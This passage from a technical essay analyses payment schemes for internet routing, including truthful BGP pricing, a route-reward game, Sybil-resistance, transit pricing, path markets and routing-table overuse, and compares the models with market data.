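| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 0 | 0 |

B cannot raise its payment by lying, because L includes c and B's declaration cancels out. B receives 5 minus C's cost of 1, or 4, whatever it declares, as long as the packet goes through it. If B declared 3.5, the path would appear to cost 4.5 and B would still receive 4. If it declared 5, the packet would go through A and B would lose its profit. Understating doesn't help either. If B's true cost were 4.5 and it declared 2, it would carry the packet, receive 4 and lose 0.5.

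Paying networks what they declare would not work, because B would be tempted to declare almost 4 and C almost 3. If both did, their path would appear to cost about 7, and the packet would go through A at a true cost of 5 instead of 3.

Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that if packets always take the cheapest path and networks that carry no traffic receive nothing, no other payment rule can make honesty optimal regardless of what others declare. But this guarantee covers only networks acting alone. If B and C agreed to declare costs of zero, each would receive 0 + (5 − 0) = 5, and their combined payment would rise from 7 to 10 without changing the route.

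### Carrying the prices in BGP messages

The networks can calculate these prices without a central computer. BGP advertisements already contain the path, and the mechanism adds the networks' declared costs and a price for each network that carries the packets.

Each router starts with infinite prices and lowers them as it learns of cheaper detours. When A advertises its direct link to D to S, S can calculate that avoiding B costs at most 5, so B's price is at most 2 + (5 − 3) = 4. E's advertisement gives a limit of 2 + (8 − 3) = 7, which doesn't lower the price. If another network, T, sends its packets through S, T can use the same detours, so S's price for B is also an upper limit on T's. The correct price is the lowest limit that any neighbour provides.

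BGP needs as many rounds to find the cheapest paths as the longest of those paths has hops. Computing the prices adds at most as many rounds as the longest detour has hops. Feigenbaum and colleagues found that, on a map of the internet, the longest of the cheapest paths had 8 hops and the longest detour had 11. Storing the prices enlarges routing tables only by a constant factor.

But networks run this computation themselves, so a network that declares its cost honestly could still tamper with the prices. Signing every message would make this tampering detectable, but BGP would then need a system for managing the keys.

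### Overpayment and the central payer

In the example, payments of 7 cover a path that costs 3, but the gap can be much larger. Feigenbaum and colleagues describe a case where a network receives 9 for carrying a packet at a cost of 1, because the only detour costs 9. The ratio of payment to cost has no upper limit, and any rule that avoided such overpayment would have to give up honesty, give up the cheapest path, or pay networks that carry nothing.

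They tested how much this might matter by giving every network on their map a cost of 1. The average price was 1.44 and the highest was 9. Sixty-four percent of prices were exactly 1, which means an equally cheap detour existed, and 28% were 2. They suggest that high prices would not last, because another network would build a link to capture some of the revenue. The test probably understates the problem, since equal costs make ties common. It also covered only 5,773 of the map's 9,107 networks, chosen so that every path had a detour.

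If there is no detour, L₋ is infinite and the formula gives no price. The mechanism therefore cannot work on a line or a tree, where each distributor is a monopolist. The reward game produces prices there, though they can be enormous.

Someone also has to fund the payments. Feigenbaum and colleagues suggest that each network keep a running total of what it owes for its packets and submit it to an accounting system, whose design they leave open. If the system charged S the full 7, S and A would both do better with a private deal at 6. Whoever funds the payments would have to forbid such deals or cover part of the price. Khoury and Abdallah note that mechanisms of this kind generally assume a subsidy. They cite a theorem that no cost-sharing scheme can guarantee honesty, the most efficient outcome and a balanced budget all at once.

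### Payments for general routing policies

Feigenbaum, Ramachandran and Schapira extended this approach to networks that value routes for reasons other than cost. As Khoury and Abdallah describe it, a central bank pays each network according to how much its participation raises the value of other networks' routes:

pᵢ = Σⱼ (vⱼ with i − vⱼ without i)

Suppose two networks route through network i and value their routes at 10 and 7. Without i, their best routes would be worth 6 and 5, so i receives 4 + 2 = 6. The lowest-cost formula also pays a network the amount by which its participation benefits the others. The other networks bear a cost of 1 for S's packet if B takes part and 5 if it doesn't, so B receives 4.

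Network i's payoff is the value of its own route plus the value of the other networks' routes, minus an amount it cannot influence, so it can gain only by raising the total. Honesty is then optimal if BGP finds the routes with the highest total value when all networks are honest. It does so for some kinds of policy but not in general.

The extension left open whether direct payments between networks could replace the bank. The reward game has no bank, but it does not settle the question, because its payments give networks no reason to reveal how they value their routes.

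### False counts

Khoury and colleagues argue that allowing payments only between neighbours makes their game harder to manipulate. But neighbours have little reason to check each other's claims. Suppose D promises 11 on the five-network line, and one network reports a customer that does not exist. The liar keeps its full incoming reward because it has nobody to share it with, and every network between it and D earns its usual margin.

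| Network that lies | Its gain | Gain to networks nearer D | D's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

When network 4 makes a false claim, the networks that pass it on gain more than network 4 does. Inventing a customer is also more profitable than finding one, since network 1 earns 11 on a false customer and 6 on a real one.

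D could check some claims at random. If it checked one claim in ten, network 1 would keep the 11 from a false claim nine times out of ten, so the penalty would have to be at least 99. D has no contract with more distant networks such as network 4, so it would have to fine network 1 for their false claims. Network 1 could then recover the money from network 2, and so on. This would at least give suppliers a reason to check the claims they pass on.

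### Proof of a customer

Khoury and Abdallah suggest that route verification and cryptography could prevent false counts. For example, each customer could sign a dated statement that names D's block and the path it uses. Network 4 would then need network 5's signature to claim it as a customer. D would need the customers' names as well as their number, because a network with two suppliers could otherwise sign for both.

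Network 4 could register a second network and sign on its behalf, so besides a signature, the proof would have to show that the customer is independent of network 4 and uses the route. D could look for traffic from the customer's addresses, but a small network might hold the route for years without sending D a packet.

A fake network earns its owner as much as a false count would, minus the cost of maintaining the fake. That cost would have to be at least 11 to deter network 1. If many destinations offered rewards, the owner could register one fake network and use it to collect from all of them.

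Fake networks would also undermine the lowest-cost mechanism. If a single network with a cost of 3 replaced B and C, it would receive 3 + (5 − 3) = 5, but it could receive 7 by posing as B and C.

### The likeness to multi-level marketing

In multi-level marketing, people sell a product and also earn commission on their recruits' sales. Khoury and Abdallah acknowledge that their game resembles this, and that such schemes can reward recruiting more than selling. They reply that recruiting a distributor in their game is a sale, because every distributor uses the route itself. They add that falling rewards eliminate the pyramid effect.

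The reply works for honest networks. All the money comes from D, and networks pay nothing to join. Even the last network on the line covers its cost, so no network needs to recruit others to avoid a loss, though those that join early still do best.

The reply does not address invented recruits, which are a bigger problem here than in marketing because a fake network does not have to buy anything. A fake salesperson has to buy the product, and Chen and colleagues point to schemes that cap commissions so that inventing one is never profitable.

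### Promising more than one receives

Khoury and Abdallah also mention that a network might promise more than it receives to win a customer. On the three-network ring, networks 1 and 2 each promise 9 of the 10 they receive, and network 2 loses the tie. It could win by promising 11, but would lose 1 on the sale. Promising 11 makes sense only if network 2 earns more than 1 from carrying network 3's traffic, or does not intend to pay.

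Such promises could stop routes from settling even if networks keep their promises. Suppose D promises 10 to each of X, Y and Z. Y promises X 11 while Y uses its own link, and nothing otherwise. Z makes the same offer to Y, and X makes it to Z. Each network now prefers its neighbour's link to its own whenever the neighbour is using that link, so the networks again switch routes endlessly.

To prevent this, a supplier would have to prove to its customer that it receives more than it promises. The supplier would reveal its margin if it showed the customer its own contract, but cryptographic methods exist for proving that one number is larger than another without disclosing the larger one.

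### What resistance to fake identities costs

Fake identities, also called Sybils, are a problem in paid searches too. Under the halving rule from the balloon challenge, someone who found a balloon and invented a recruiter would receive $3,000 instead of $2,000. The real recruiter's share would fall from $1,000 to $500.

Fixed promises do better in a search where each participant picks at random among the answers it hears. Chen and colleagues prove that nobody has a reason to create fakes in the equilibrium with fixed promises. The searcher pays a fixed sum for one answer, so a participant with several identities only divides its own share among them. This does not hold in the route game, where D makes a separate payment for every network, so each fake brings in more money.

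Fixed promises are also expensive, so Chen and colleagues designed an alternative that gives most of the money to the answer holder and the direct referrer. Only one of a participant's identities can be the direct referrer, no matter how many the participant creates. Referral rewards also fall with distance from the searcher, so inserting fake identities pushes the participant down to a smaller reward. Someone who has the answer could still invent a chain of referrers. To prevent this, the scheme pays an answer holder at least as much as such a chain could collect, and these payments make up most of the scheme's cost.

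On a chain where one participant in n has the answer, the expected cost of searching h levels grows in proportion to nh². In the earlier example, with one answer holder in a hundred and 69 levels to search, nh² is 476,100, whereas fixed promises required a reward of at least 93 digits. If nobody could create fakes, paying 1 to everyone on the path would be enough, for a total of at most 69. Resisting fakes is therefore expensive even with a good design. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, no scheme that resists fakes on a chain is cheaper.

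Their scheme relies on participants not knowing where the answer is. Someone who knew could place fakes profitably, so it would offer little protection in a game with full information. *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism* describes a scheme without this weakness. If x(j, n) is the reward for the jth person on a path of n people, fakes never pay as long as

x(j, n) ≥ x(j, n + 1) + x(j + 1, n + 1)

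The left side is what a person earns honestly, and the right side is what they earn by posing as two people. One rule that satisfies this condition is

x(j, n) = (1 − α)^(j−1) α^(n−j) δ

where δ sets the size of the rewards and α is below 1/2. If δ is $900 and α is 1/3, the rewards are as follows.

| People on the path | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 | – | – | $900 |
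| 2 | $300 | $600 | – | $900 |
| 3 | $100 | $200 | $400 | $700 |

On a path of two, the person with the answer receives $600. If they posed as two people, they would receive $200 and $400, the same total. However, rewards shrink quickly on longer paths. On a path of ten, the first person receives about 5 cents and has little reason to pass the question on if doing so costs anything.

The scheme is also open to collusion. Three people who pose as one receive $900 instead of $700. No scheme of this kind can resist both fakes and groups of three or more colluders while paying everyone on the path. Applying the condition on fakes twice gives

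x(j, n) ≥ x(j, n + 2) + 2x(j + 1, n + 2) + x(j + 2, n + 2)

To deter three people from posing as one, x(j, n) must be no larger than the sum of their three separate rewards. This condition and the one that deters fakes can both hold only if the person in the middle receives nothing. The only schemes that resist fakes and collusion by groups of any size pay just the first and last people on the path. On an internet route, such a scheme would pay nothing to the networks in the middle, whose unpaid costs were a reason for creating the reward game.

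None of these schemes would stop a network from inventing customers. A searcher can check whether an answer is correct, but in the route game D pays for each customer, including fake ones. If D used the $900 scheme, network 1 would receive $900 for taking the route and another $900 ($300 + $600) for inventing one customer. Changing the amounts would not help, because any payment that gives a network a reason to find customers also gives it a reason to invent them, unless fakes are expensive to create.

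### False paths that attract traffic

A network with real customers can still lie about where it sends their traffic. *Rationality and Traffic Attraction* (Goldberg, Halevi and colleagues, 2008) studies networks that care about their own routes and also gain from incoming traffic. It shows that verifying paths is then no longer enough to make honesty optimal.

In one example, M can reach D directly or through N, and it prefers N. C has its own link to D but would rather go through M if M uses its direct link. If M honestly advertises the path through N, C uses its own link. M does better by advertising its direct link and secretly sending the traffic through N, because it then attracts C's traffic and keeps its preferred route. Path verification does not catch the lie, because D did advertise the direct link to M.

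M could also falsely include C in a path it advertises to a third network. C's loop check would then discard any version of that path it later received. Goldberg and colleagues show that a network can gain from this even when networks choose routes only by neighbour. The trick would also work in the reward game. Suppose M receives 10 and promises 5 to N, which promises 4 to C, and M also has a direct link to C. If C buys from N, M earns 5 on C. M could earn 6 by matching N's offer, if C broke the tie in M's favour. But if M adds C's number to the path it sends N, C discards N's offer, and M can promise C just 1 and earn 9.

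Path verification prevents this trick because C never advertised such a path. A weaker check, called loop verification, also works. C raises an alarm when it sees its own number in a path it did not advertise, and the network responsible faces a penalty.

Goldberg and colleagues looked for conditions that make honesty optimal again, assuming no dispute wheel. Some of these conditions require consistent preferences, meaning that a network ranks the routes through a neighbour in the same order as the neighbour does. C violates this in the first example, because M prefers the path through N and C prefers M's direct link. Consistent advertising means that if a network advertises a route to a neighbour, it also advertises to that neighbour every route it likes at least as much. Under all-or-nothing advertising, a network tells each neighbour about every acceptable route or none.

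| What incoming traffic is worth | Verification needed | How networks choose routes | How networks advertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends only on where it starts | paths | consistent preferences | consistently |
| Depends only on where it starts | none | by neighbour only | all or nothing |
| Counts only if it comes directly from a customer, under the Gao–Rexford rules | paths or loops | consistent preferences, and such customers choose among peers and providers by neighbour only | consistently |
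| Can depend on the path it takes | paths or loops | by neighbour only | all or nothing |

Most of these conditions are unrealistic, as Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, all-or-nothing advertising often conflicts with the Gao–Rexford export rule. The results in the last two rows rule out only lies that lead to better stable routes, and leave open whether a network could gain by keeping routes unstable.

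The reward game is closest to the last row, because a distributor's margin on a customer depends on which neighbour the customer comes through. But the networks in this game do not choose routes by neighbour alone, since what a neighbour promises can change when that neighbour changes its own route. The theorem therefore does not show that verification would make these networks honest.

The alternative is to check where packets actually go. This is hard because a dishonest network could send test packets along the advertised path and ordinary traffic along another. The tests must therefore look like ordinary traffic, which usually makes their overhead grow with the amount of traffic. Every network on the path also has to take part.

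Even honest networks may not spread routes widely. Goldberg and colleagues show that when only direct customers' traffic counts, one of M's best strategies is to advertise its routes honestly to its customers and tell its peers and providers nothing. In one example, this strategy wins M a customer's direct traffic but may leave another network with no route to D. That is worse for D than M's original lie, which still gave C a working route.

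## Comparing the model with how transit is sold

Networks already pay to be reachable when they buy transit, so the transit market is a natural test of the reward game. The direction of payment in the market matches the game better than it first appears to. But the basis for payment differs, because a transit bill depends on traffic, not on how many networks hold the customer's routes.

### What a transit customer pays

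A transit customer usually commits to a minimum rate of traffic and pays a monthly price per megabit per second (Mbps). The provider measures the traffic, typically every five minutes, discards the busiest 5% of the month's measurements and bills for the highest one left, the 95th percentile. Castro (2015), in *Economics of Internet Interdomain Interconnections*, gives the payment as

bill = price × max(95th percentile, committed rate)

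A customer that commits to 20,000 Mbps at $0.25 per Mbps pays $6,250 if its 95th percentile is 25,000 Mbps, but still pays $5,000 if its 95th percentile is only 10,000 Mbps. The discarded measurements cover 36 hours of a 30-day month, so the customer could fill its link for an hour every day without raising its bill.

Boudreau (2026) reports in *IP Transit Pricing in 2026* that the price of a 100-gigabit port in major cities fell by 17% a year between 2023 and 2026, or about 43% in total. The lowest offers were $0.03 per Mbps. Prices still depend heavily on location and regulation. In Seoul, where the government sets commercial terms for domestic interconnection, the price fell by only 4% a year, to $0.82. In Mumbai it fell by 35% a year, to $0.97.

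The price per Mbps also falls with volume, which leaves room for a small provider to buy one large port and resell its capacity in smaller pieces. *IP Transit Pricing Trends in Asia* (Boudreau, 2026) compares the prices of 100-gigabit and 10-gigabit ports in three cities. The last column below is our own calculation of the share of revenue a reseller could keep if it sold one 100-gigabit port as ten 10-gigabit ports at the going rate.

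| City | Price per Mbps on a 100-gigabit port | Price of that port relative to a 10-gigabit port | Reseller's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | $0.26 | 6 times | 40% |
| Jakarta | $1.21 | 8.1 times | 19% |
| Manila | $2.25 | 9.4 times | 6% |

These shares are before the reseller's own costs and depend on it finding ten buyers. The reseller can earn more if its customers are busy at different times. Suppose an office network uses 10,000 Mbps by day and 2,000 at night, and a household network does the reverse. Each pays for 10,000, but together they never use more than 12,000, so the reseller buys 12,000 and sells 20,000.

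In Castro's example, two networks together spend $66,000 on transit. Moving most of one network's traffic onto the other's contract cuts the total to $55,000 for the same amount of traffic. The calculation uses one provider's published prices and traffic estimated from an internet exchange.

Resellers keep a margin in both the game and the market, but for different reasons. In the game's five-network line, network 1 earned most of the profit because D could reach other networks only through it. In the market, a transit reseller earns its margin by combining customers, and its supplier's price for small ports limits what it can charge.

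### Who pays at each step

Suppose D buys transit from A, which buys it from P, one of the largest networks. C buys transit from B, which buys it from Q, another of the largest. P and Q peer. D's advertisement travels from D to A, then to P, Q, B and C in turn.

As in the game, D pays A and A pays P, but no payment passes between P and Q. Zarchy, Dovrolis and colleagues (2016) explain in *Nash-Peering* that the largest networks, which have no transit providers, must all peer with one another without payment. Castro estimates that there are only a handful of them. Beyond Q, the payments run in the opposite direction: B pays Q and C pays B, each for access to the whole internet, including D. In the game, money for D's route would flow outwards all the way to C.

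This apparently serious failure of the model comes partly from considering only one destination. C also wants to be reachable, so it would promise rewards for its own route. The six networks form a line, so the earlier equilibrium applies in both directions. If C and D each promise 11, the total payments are as follows.

| Link | For D's route | For C's route | Net payment in the game | Payment in the market |
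|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and A | D pays 55 | A pays 1 | D pays 54 | D pays |
| A and P | A pays 20 | P pays 4 | A pays 16 | A pays |
| P and Q | P pays 9 | Q pays 9 | none | none |
| Q and B | Q pays 4 | B pays 20 | B pays 16 | B pays |
| B and C | B pays 1 | C pays 55 | C pays 54 | C pays |

On every link, net payments in the game go in the same direction as in the market. The game is therefore consistent with unpaid peering between P and Q, as long as they stand to gain about equally from each other's customers.

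The game's payments differ from those under transit contracts when the two sides are unequal. If D advertised ten blocks instead of one, the game would multiply its payments by ten, and P would owe Q 90 while receiving only 9. Under a transit contract, D's bill would stay the same unless its traffic changed, and P would still owe Q nothing. If D's traffic doubled, its transit bill could double too, but the game's payments would not change. In 2025 the US Department of Agriculture removed some 3,000 routing entries, which would have saved it a lot of money under the game's contract but would not have lowered its bill under an ordinary transit contract.

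Zarchy and colleagues propose that two peers split the savings from a direct link equally, through a cash payment like the one in the earlier agreement between M and N. Ordinary unpaid peering is the special case in which both save the same amount. The scheme could give members of the group at the top an economic reason to peer with outsiders, which they currently lack. But because the scheme depends on the cost of carrying traffic, it would not reward Q for storing an extra route either.

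### How far rewards would have to travel

The minimum reward in the game grows very quickly with the length of a line, so its cost on the real internet depends on how far away networks are. Potaroo's *AS65000 BGP Routing Table Analysis Report* (2026) gives the distance from one measuring point to each of 78,204 networks on 17 February 2026, with an average of about 4.5 hops. The table shows these distances alongside the minimum reward for a line of each length.

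| Distance in hops | Networks at exactly this distance | Share of networks within it | Minimum reward on a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33,807 | 54.0% | 5 |
| 5 | 28,297 | 90.2% | 11 |
| 6 | 6,072 | 98.0% | 35 |
| 8 | 300 | 99.9% | 875 |
| 14 | 4 | 100% | 522,956,315 |

Full reach means that even the furthest network must get a route, so the relevant distance is 14 hops, although the average would suggest a reward of 11 or less. Khoury and colleagues mention short average paths as a reason for hope, but these do not show that a small reward is enough for full reach. The decline in average path length that APNIC observed during 2025 does not show this either, since a few remote networks barely affect the average.

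Unlike a line, the internet branches. If it branched evenly, like the complete binary tree, a reward of 14 would be enough. Near the measuring point it branches much faster than a binary tree, with the third hop multiplying the number of networks reached by 38 and the fourth by five.

The benefit disappears further out. The fifth hop increases the number of networks reached by two thirds, the sixth increases it by 9%, and the fourteenth adds four networks to about 78,200. Suppose one neighbour of D supplied every network beyond it, and could leave out only those last four by promising one unit less. It would keep them only if its margin were at least about 19,550, because it would be giving up one unit on every other network to gain four customers. This is the problem of the uneven tree on a much larger scale. The actual minimum depends on how the remote networks connect as well as on their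 distances.

But D has a good reason not to pay for them. The four furthest networks advertise only 1,280 addresses between them. Networks that use a default route also don't need to store D's entry, even if they have customers of their own, so a whole chain of remote networks could rely on defaults. Many edge networks have several providers and may want detailed routes, but D does not need all of them to hold its entry. The steep growth of rewards would therefore matter much less if D paid only for the networks that need its entry.

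These distances describe one place with only two direct neighbours, but a better-connected destination would probably be closer to most networks. They also describe routes that reached the measuring point, but D's own advertisements might take different paths outwards. And a payment scheme could change which routes networks chose.

Some published path lengths are also misleading because networks often repeat their own number in a path to make it look longer and discourage others from using it. APNIC's routing table report for June 2026 lists an average path length of 4.7 and a maximum of 69, but it also lists one network whose number appears 61 times in a row. In Potaroo's data, the longest path falls from 97 to 15 when the repeats are removed.

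### Markets for paths

*MINT* (Valancius, Feamster and colleagues, 2008) proposes selling routes more directly, through a market in which an edge network buys a complete path from several providers at once. A later report, *Towards an Internet Connectivity Market* (Valancius, Sundaresan and colleagues), describes the design in detail.

Each provider advertises segments, which are connections across its network between two exchange points, and sets a price and capacity for each. A central mediator collects these offers. A buyer specifies the path's endpoints, the capacity and duration it needs, and the most it will pay. The mediator finds the cheapest combination of segments with enough capacity, and the buyer pays the sum of their prices. MINT would run alongside BGP, so networks could use ordinary routes for the rest of their traffic.

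In the reward game, D's reward pays networks to spread a route, regardless of who later uses it. A MINT buyer instead pays for capacity on one path. The payment goes directly to every provider on that path, so none of them has to pass on part of what it receives.

Valancius and colleagues simulated MINT, mainly on a small network of 24 exchanges and 218 segments that resembled a larger one built from a public database. Compared with a market restricted to BGP's paths, MINT roughly doubled the use of available capacity, satisfied about 25% more requests and raised the combined gains of buyers and sellers by 116%.

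The comparison favours MINT in some respects. The simulated demand was designed to fill the network's capacity, much of which BGP's paths could not reach. The BGP market also sold individual segments at changing prices, unlike real transit providers. This isolates the benefit of having more paths, but the 116% is not an estimate of the gain over today's contracts.

Sellers in the simulation followed a fixed rule instead of setting prices strategically. Each doubled a segment's price when more than 80% of its capacity was in use and halved it when less than 80% was. Prices settled within about 50 updates, but a seller might have earned more by following another rule. The reward game is much simpler, but it accounts for whether a player could gain by changing its price.

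Enforcement seems to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Valancius and colleagues calculated that a mediator could store 400 million segments in 27 gigabytes of memory, but they left enforcement for future work. They suggested that exchange points could monitor traffic and that buyers would at least have direct contracts with the providers on their paths.

*Route Bazaar* (Castro, Panda and colleagues, 2015) concentrates on enforcement and replaces the mediator with a public ledger, a shared record that no single participant controls. Providers advertise segments there with a price and a promised speed and capacity. In one example, a customer can buy a path with a 15-millisecond delay for $60 or one with a 13-millisecond delay for $65. The customer chooses the cheaper path, and each provider on it can accept or refuse.

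Once traffic flows, everyone on the path records when a sampled packet passed and how much traffic was moving. In the example, the packet crosses the first segment in 4 milliseconds and the second in 9, within the promised 5 and 10. The providers then record whether the customer paid. Encryption hides which path each record belongs to, but the participants can reveal the details to an arbitrator in a dispute.

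The records discourage participants from breaking contracts, because future customers and providers can see each participant's history, but they do not enforce the contracts by themselves. A participant with a bad history could return under a new name, although Castro and colleagues expect large networks to care too much about their reputations to do this. As in other traffic tests, providers that know in advance which packets to sample could treat them better than the rest.

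Castro's thesis has a chapter on Route Bazaar but includes no prototype or measurements. Neither proposal reports a deployment. Trading in capacity itself is older than either proposal. Valancius and colleagues mention a bandwidth market that Enron proposed in 1999 and an exchange called Band-X, where buyers might have had to assemble complete paths themselves.

### Why advertisers overuse the routing table

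The reward game starts from the concern that networks may not spread a route unless someone pays them. Lutu and Bagnulo, in *The Tragedy of the Internet Routing Commons*, start from the opposite concern, that networks advertise too many routes because others bear most of the cost. Besides balancing incoming traffic, splitting a block can make its addresses harder to hijack. In their game, each of N networks chooses how many entries to advertise, and its payoff is

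uᵢ = pᵢ v(P) − c × min(P, Pₘₐₓ)

Network i advertises pᵢ entries, and all networks together advertise P. Each entry is worth v(P) to its advertiser, and storing it costs a network c. A router can hold at most Pₘₐₓ entries.

While routers have room, v(P) is a constant, v₀. An extra entry gives its advertiser a net gain of v₀ − c, but storing it costs the N networks a total of Nc. The advertiser adds the entry whenever v₀ is larger than c, but it is worthwhile overall only if v₀ is at least Nc. With 78,204 networks and a storage cost of 1 per network, a network would advertise an entry worth 100 to itself even though it cost the others 78,203.

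Lutu and Bagnulo concentrate on what happens once routers are full and start discarding entries at random. The value of each entry then falls as the total rises. Each network stops when the value of one more entry equals the harm to its own existing entries, whereas the best outcome for everyone would also take account of the harm to other networks' entries:

| | Condition | Total if v(P) = a − P² |
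|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | v(P) + (P/N) v′(P) = 0 | P² = aN/(N + 2) |
| Best total | v(P) + P v′(P) = 0 | P² = a/3 |

Here v′(P) is the rate at which the value changes as P rises, and a is a constant. With many networks, the equilibrium has about 73% more entries than the best total. The benefit lost also grows with N. With ten networks, each would get about 2.5 times as much benefit from its entries at the best total as at equilibrium, and with 100 networks about 20 times as much.

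These ratios depend heavily on the formula for v(P). Lutu and Bagnulo choose a so that entries become worthless when P reaches N times Pₘₐₓ. With ten networks, even the supposedly best total is then 5.8 times what routers can hold. This is hard to reconcile with random discarding, because if routers keep only a fraction Pₘₐₓ/P of entries, and an entry's value is proportional to its chance of being kept, advertising beyond capacity adds nothing to the total value. The simpler result for routers with spare room is more convincing, and more relevant as long as routers can hold the whole table.

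The evidence suggests that networks advertise more entries than they need. APNIC's June 2026 report estimates that combining entries as far as possible would shrink the table by a factor of 2.6. In Potaroo's data, 47% of the entries already covered by a larger block follow the same path as that block, so they do not affect where traffic from the measurement point goes. Some of these entries may still change paths elsewhere or protect against hijacking. During 2025, the number of entries rose by 5% while the total number of advertised addresses stayed about the same.

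Lutu and Bagnulo propose charging each network for the harm its entries do to others. As long as routers have room, the charge would equal the other networks' storage costs. On the five-network line, D would pay 5 for its route, compared with 55 in the reward game, because no distributor would add a margin. But someone would have to set and collect the charge, which the reward game avoids by using private contracts.

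The commons game fits today's routing table better, since networks store over a million entries without being rewarded for it. However, it treats every network as a single router that receives every advertisement, so it cannot predict which path a route takes or where it stops. The reward game would become more relevant if operators started refusing routes that nobody paid them to hold.

### A checklist for comparing a model with data

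- Compare who pays whom on each link with real contracts, after combining the payments for routes in both directions.
- Double the customer's traffic, then its number of address blocks, and compare the change in its bill with the model's prediction.
- Use the full range of distances between networks, remove repeated numbers from paths, and measure from several places.
- Solve the model on uneven networks taken from real data as well as on lines and complete trees.
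- Find out whether participants choose their prices or follow a rule that the modeller gave them.
- Compare any proposed scheme with contracts that networks actually use.
- Look for common behaviour that the model rules out, such as storing routes without payment.
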